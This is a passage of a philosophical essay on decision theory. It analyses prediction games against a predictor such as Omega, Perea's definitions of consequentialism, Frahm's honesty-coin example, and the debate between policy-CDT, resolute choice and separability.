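Suppose first that the copy shares the player's beliefs but does not always pick the same word as her. If it thinks "zero" and "one" are equally likely predictions, it expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 from either word. This is correct, because Omega is predicting the player, not the copy, so the copy wins half the time whichever word it picks. Now suppose the player chooses a word by the same calculation. Omega foresees her word, and she loses 0.96 on average, even though the probabilities she used were right for her as well as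 for the copy.

Suppose instead that the copy is so exact that it always says the same word as the player when it has the same options. Omega's prediction of her then matches the copy's word 99% of the time too, and the copy also loses 0.96. The copy's choice is now evidence about the prediction, so the copy faces the same problem it was supposed to solve. We could still infer a probability for each prediction from its bets in other trees, but that would not settle whether it should use this probability when choosing its own word.

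Battigalli's assumptions hold in both cases, because the copy never influences Omega. The repair fails at the last step, which requires the player to choose as the copy does because their options and payoffs look the same. A causal theorist would accept that step because they consider the correlation between a word and its prediction irrelevant, but a follower of EDT would reject it. The device therefore shows how a player can have well-defined probabilities for an opponent's moves, but not that she should hold them fixed when the opponent can predict her.

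Aumann and Dreze's own solution has the same problem. They assume that the player can rank her actual strategies, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over both, and they give her no new bets. Her ranking must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a condition called monotonicity, which requires her to prefer one lottery to another if it gives a better result whatever her opponent does. From these assumptions they derive subjective probabilities.

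In the prediction game, these assumptions rule out leaving, whatever the player believes. A lottery that picks "zero" or "one" with equal chances has an expected payoff of 1 whichever word is predicted. Leaving pays 0 either way, so by monotonicity she must prefer the lottery. But if she thought leaving was at least as good as each word, then by the axioms of expected utility she would have to think it at least as good as the lottery too. She must therefore prefer one of the words to leaving. Monotonicity compares the options one prediction at a time, which also holds the opponent fixed. If Omega can foresee the result of the lottery, she will almost always lose 1, so the comparison is misleading.

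### An exact definition for games

Consequentialism itself can do without this comparison, as a more exact definition makes clear. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, starts from a player who has a ranking of her strategies for every belief β she might hold about her opponents' strategies. He then specifies what she counts as a consequence. Formally, a function c assigns a consequence c(s, t) to each combination of a strategy s of hers and a strategy combination t of her opponents. Her strategy and her belief together give each consequence a probability,

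P(s, β)(z) = Σ β(t), over all t for which c(s, t) = z.

Perea calls her a preference-based consequentialist if only these probabilities affect her ranking. Let t and t′ now also be strategies of hers. If s under belief β gives the same probabilities as s′ under β′, and t under β gives the same probabilities as t′ under β′, then she must rank s and t under β in the same order as s′ and t′ under β′.

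Most of game theory uses a stronger, utility-based definition, which requires a utility function w on consequences such that, under every belief, the player ranks her strategies by the expected value Σ β(t) w(c(s, t)). Anyone who satisfies this definition is also a preference-based consequentialist, but a preference-based consequentialist may not satisfy it. Perea constructs a three-player game in which one player seems indifferent between two consequences when each is compared with a third, but seems to prefer one of them when each is compared with a fourth. No utility function on consequences can represent these preferences, because the difference in utility between the two consequences would have to be the same in both comparisons.

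He proves that the two definitions agree if the player's preferences fit expected utility, none of her strategies weakly dominates another, and at least one of the following holds:

- She has only two strategies.
- Every player observes all past choices.
- There are only two players, and both remember what they have done and learned.

In these results, the consequence is the full record of moves. One round of the prediction game meets the conditions because it has two players, neither player has anything to forget, and each of her three options is better than the others under some belief or worse under another. So we can use either definition in this game.

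A player may also care about more than what actually happens. In Perea's example, you are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave the room. You might slam the door only if you believe she would have shouted at you had you stayed. You then count as a consequentialist only if the consequences include what Barbara would have done as well as what people actually did. Similarly, *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (Beckmann 2005) holds that a description of an outcome should capture everything that matters to the agent. Outcomes described in enough detail can accommodate a great variety of preferences, so consequentialism in this sense is hard to refute.

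Describing outcomes in finer detail does not help the player against Omega, though, because she misjudges how likely a loss is, not how bad it is. Adding "and Omega foresaw it" to each losing outcome would not correct her probabilities.

Perea's definitions allow this error because they compare all of a player's strategies under the same belief β. A player who expects a match whichever word she says needs two beliefs, one that favours the prediction "zero" when she considers saying "zero" and another that favours "one" when she considers saying "one". Perea does not allow for this, but we can change the definition so that each strategy s has its own belief β_s and strategies are ranked by P(s, β_s). Against Omega, both words then have a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 3, so she leaves. The prediction game therefore gives her a reason to stop using one fixed belief, but she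 can remain a consequentialist because her choice still depends only on consequences and their probabilities.

### Choosing a whole policy in advance

An agent should not always judge each act by itself, even if it knows the opponent's rule. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (Frahm, 2016) describes an omniscient being who tosses a coin and then asks someone to choose an honest or a dishonest life. The being rewards honesty with a fortune after heads and rewards dishonesty after tails, but in either case only if the person would have made the same choice after the other result.

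| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | Fortune | Nothing |
| Always dishonest | Nothing | Fortune |
| Honest after heads, dishonest after tails | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dishonest after heads, honest after tails | Nothing | Nothing |

If the coin lands on heads, a player can win only by being honest, and if it lands on tails, only by being dishonest. A player who makes the best choice in each case separately gets nothing, while one who makes the same choice in both cases wins half the time. Frahm concludes that we cannot always break the best strategy into acts that are each best on their own. We can still compare whole strategies by their expected consequences, so the example is no objection to consequentialism in the broad sense.

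The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a way to act on such comparisons. A resolute agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. In the prediction game, a resolute player who uses the worst-case rule would decide to follow her coin and not leave after seeing how it landed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT along these lines, called policy-CDT, in which an agent who cannot commit himself in advance still follows the policy he would have committed to. They apply it to the buyer who can pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's Adversarial Offer. His four possible policies are to pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or turn down everything. Turning down everything leaves him $0.20 better off than paying the fee, wherever the money is, so under policy-CDT he never pays.

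Hammond's hypothesis leads to the same verdict on the fee. If the buyer had to pick one of the four policies in a single step, ordinary CDT would not let him pay $0.20 for nothing. When the same four possibilities are spread over two days, he does pay. His behaviour thus depends on the shape of the tree and not only on the consequences it offers. That violates the hypothesis, so the payment is not a case against Hammond's consequentialism.

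However, avoiding the fee does not make the buyer better off on average. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so by causal reasoning on Monday, a policy of buying one of the boxes still looks worth at least $0.50. The buyer adopts that policy, declines to pay the fee, and buys a box, which loses him $0.25 on average instead of the certain $0.20 he would have lost by paying. Policy-CDT makes no difference in the original offer, because that offer has only one decision and choosing a policy is then the same as choosing an act.

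He could avoid this loss too if his first decision came before the prediction. On Saturday, his policy could still influence the seller's prediction on Sunday, so buying either box would be worth −$0.25 by causal reasoning, and he would plan to refuse. But his choice then depends on whether he had a decision to make on Saturday. Oesterheld and Conitzer's peppermint example shows the same oddity in Newcomb's problem. A trivial decision on Thursday, before the predictor examines the agent, changes how many boxes she takes on Saturday, even if she thinks on Thursday that she is very unlikely ever to see the boxes.

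It is also unclear whose plan policy-CDT should evaluate. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the fee. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If both use ordinary CDT, she pays to keep him away from the offer, and the couple lose $0.20 for certain, just as if he had paid it himself. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not see how policy-CDT should handle this case, since neither spouse makes both decisions.

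### The case for judging acts separately

The peppermint case is the best argument for taking each decision as it comes, because whether an agent ate a sweet on Thursday seems irrelevant to which boxes she should take on Saturday. This reasoning relies on a principle McClennen calls separability, that what an agent should do in a situation does not depend on decisions she faced earlier or could have faced instead. Hammond's theory similarly assumes that behaviour at any point depends only on the rest of the decision tree.

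Separability also spares an agent from acting against her current judgement. Suppose a causal buyer who has planned to refuse finds on Tuesday that one of the boxes looks worth at least $0.50. The seller has already filled the boxes, and the buyer reasons that nothing he does now can change their contents. If he sticks to the plan, he has to turn down what he believes is a good bet for the sake of a benefit he can no longer influence. Beckmann raises a related problem for David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", which is meant to let people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length and has much in common with resolute choice. Game theorists normally want the payoffs to reflect everything that motivates a player. If they do, it is hard to say what it would mean for her to deliberately choose the option with the lower payoff.

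An agent can judge acts one at a time without holding the probabilities of the predictions fixed across those acts. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) refuses Tuesday's purchase even when considering it on its own, without any plan. The causal buyer also judges the purchase alone, but accepts it only because he holds the prediction fixed.
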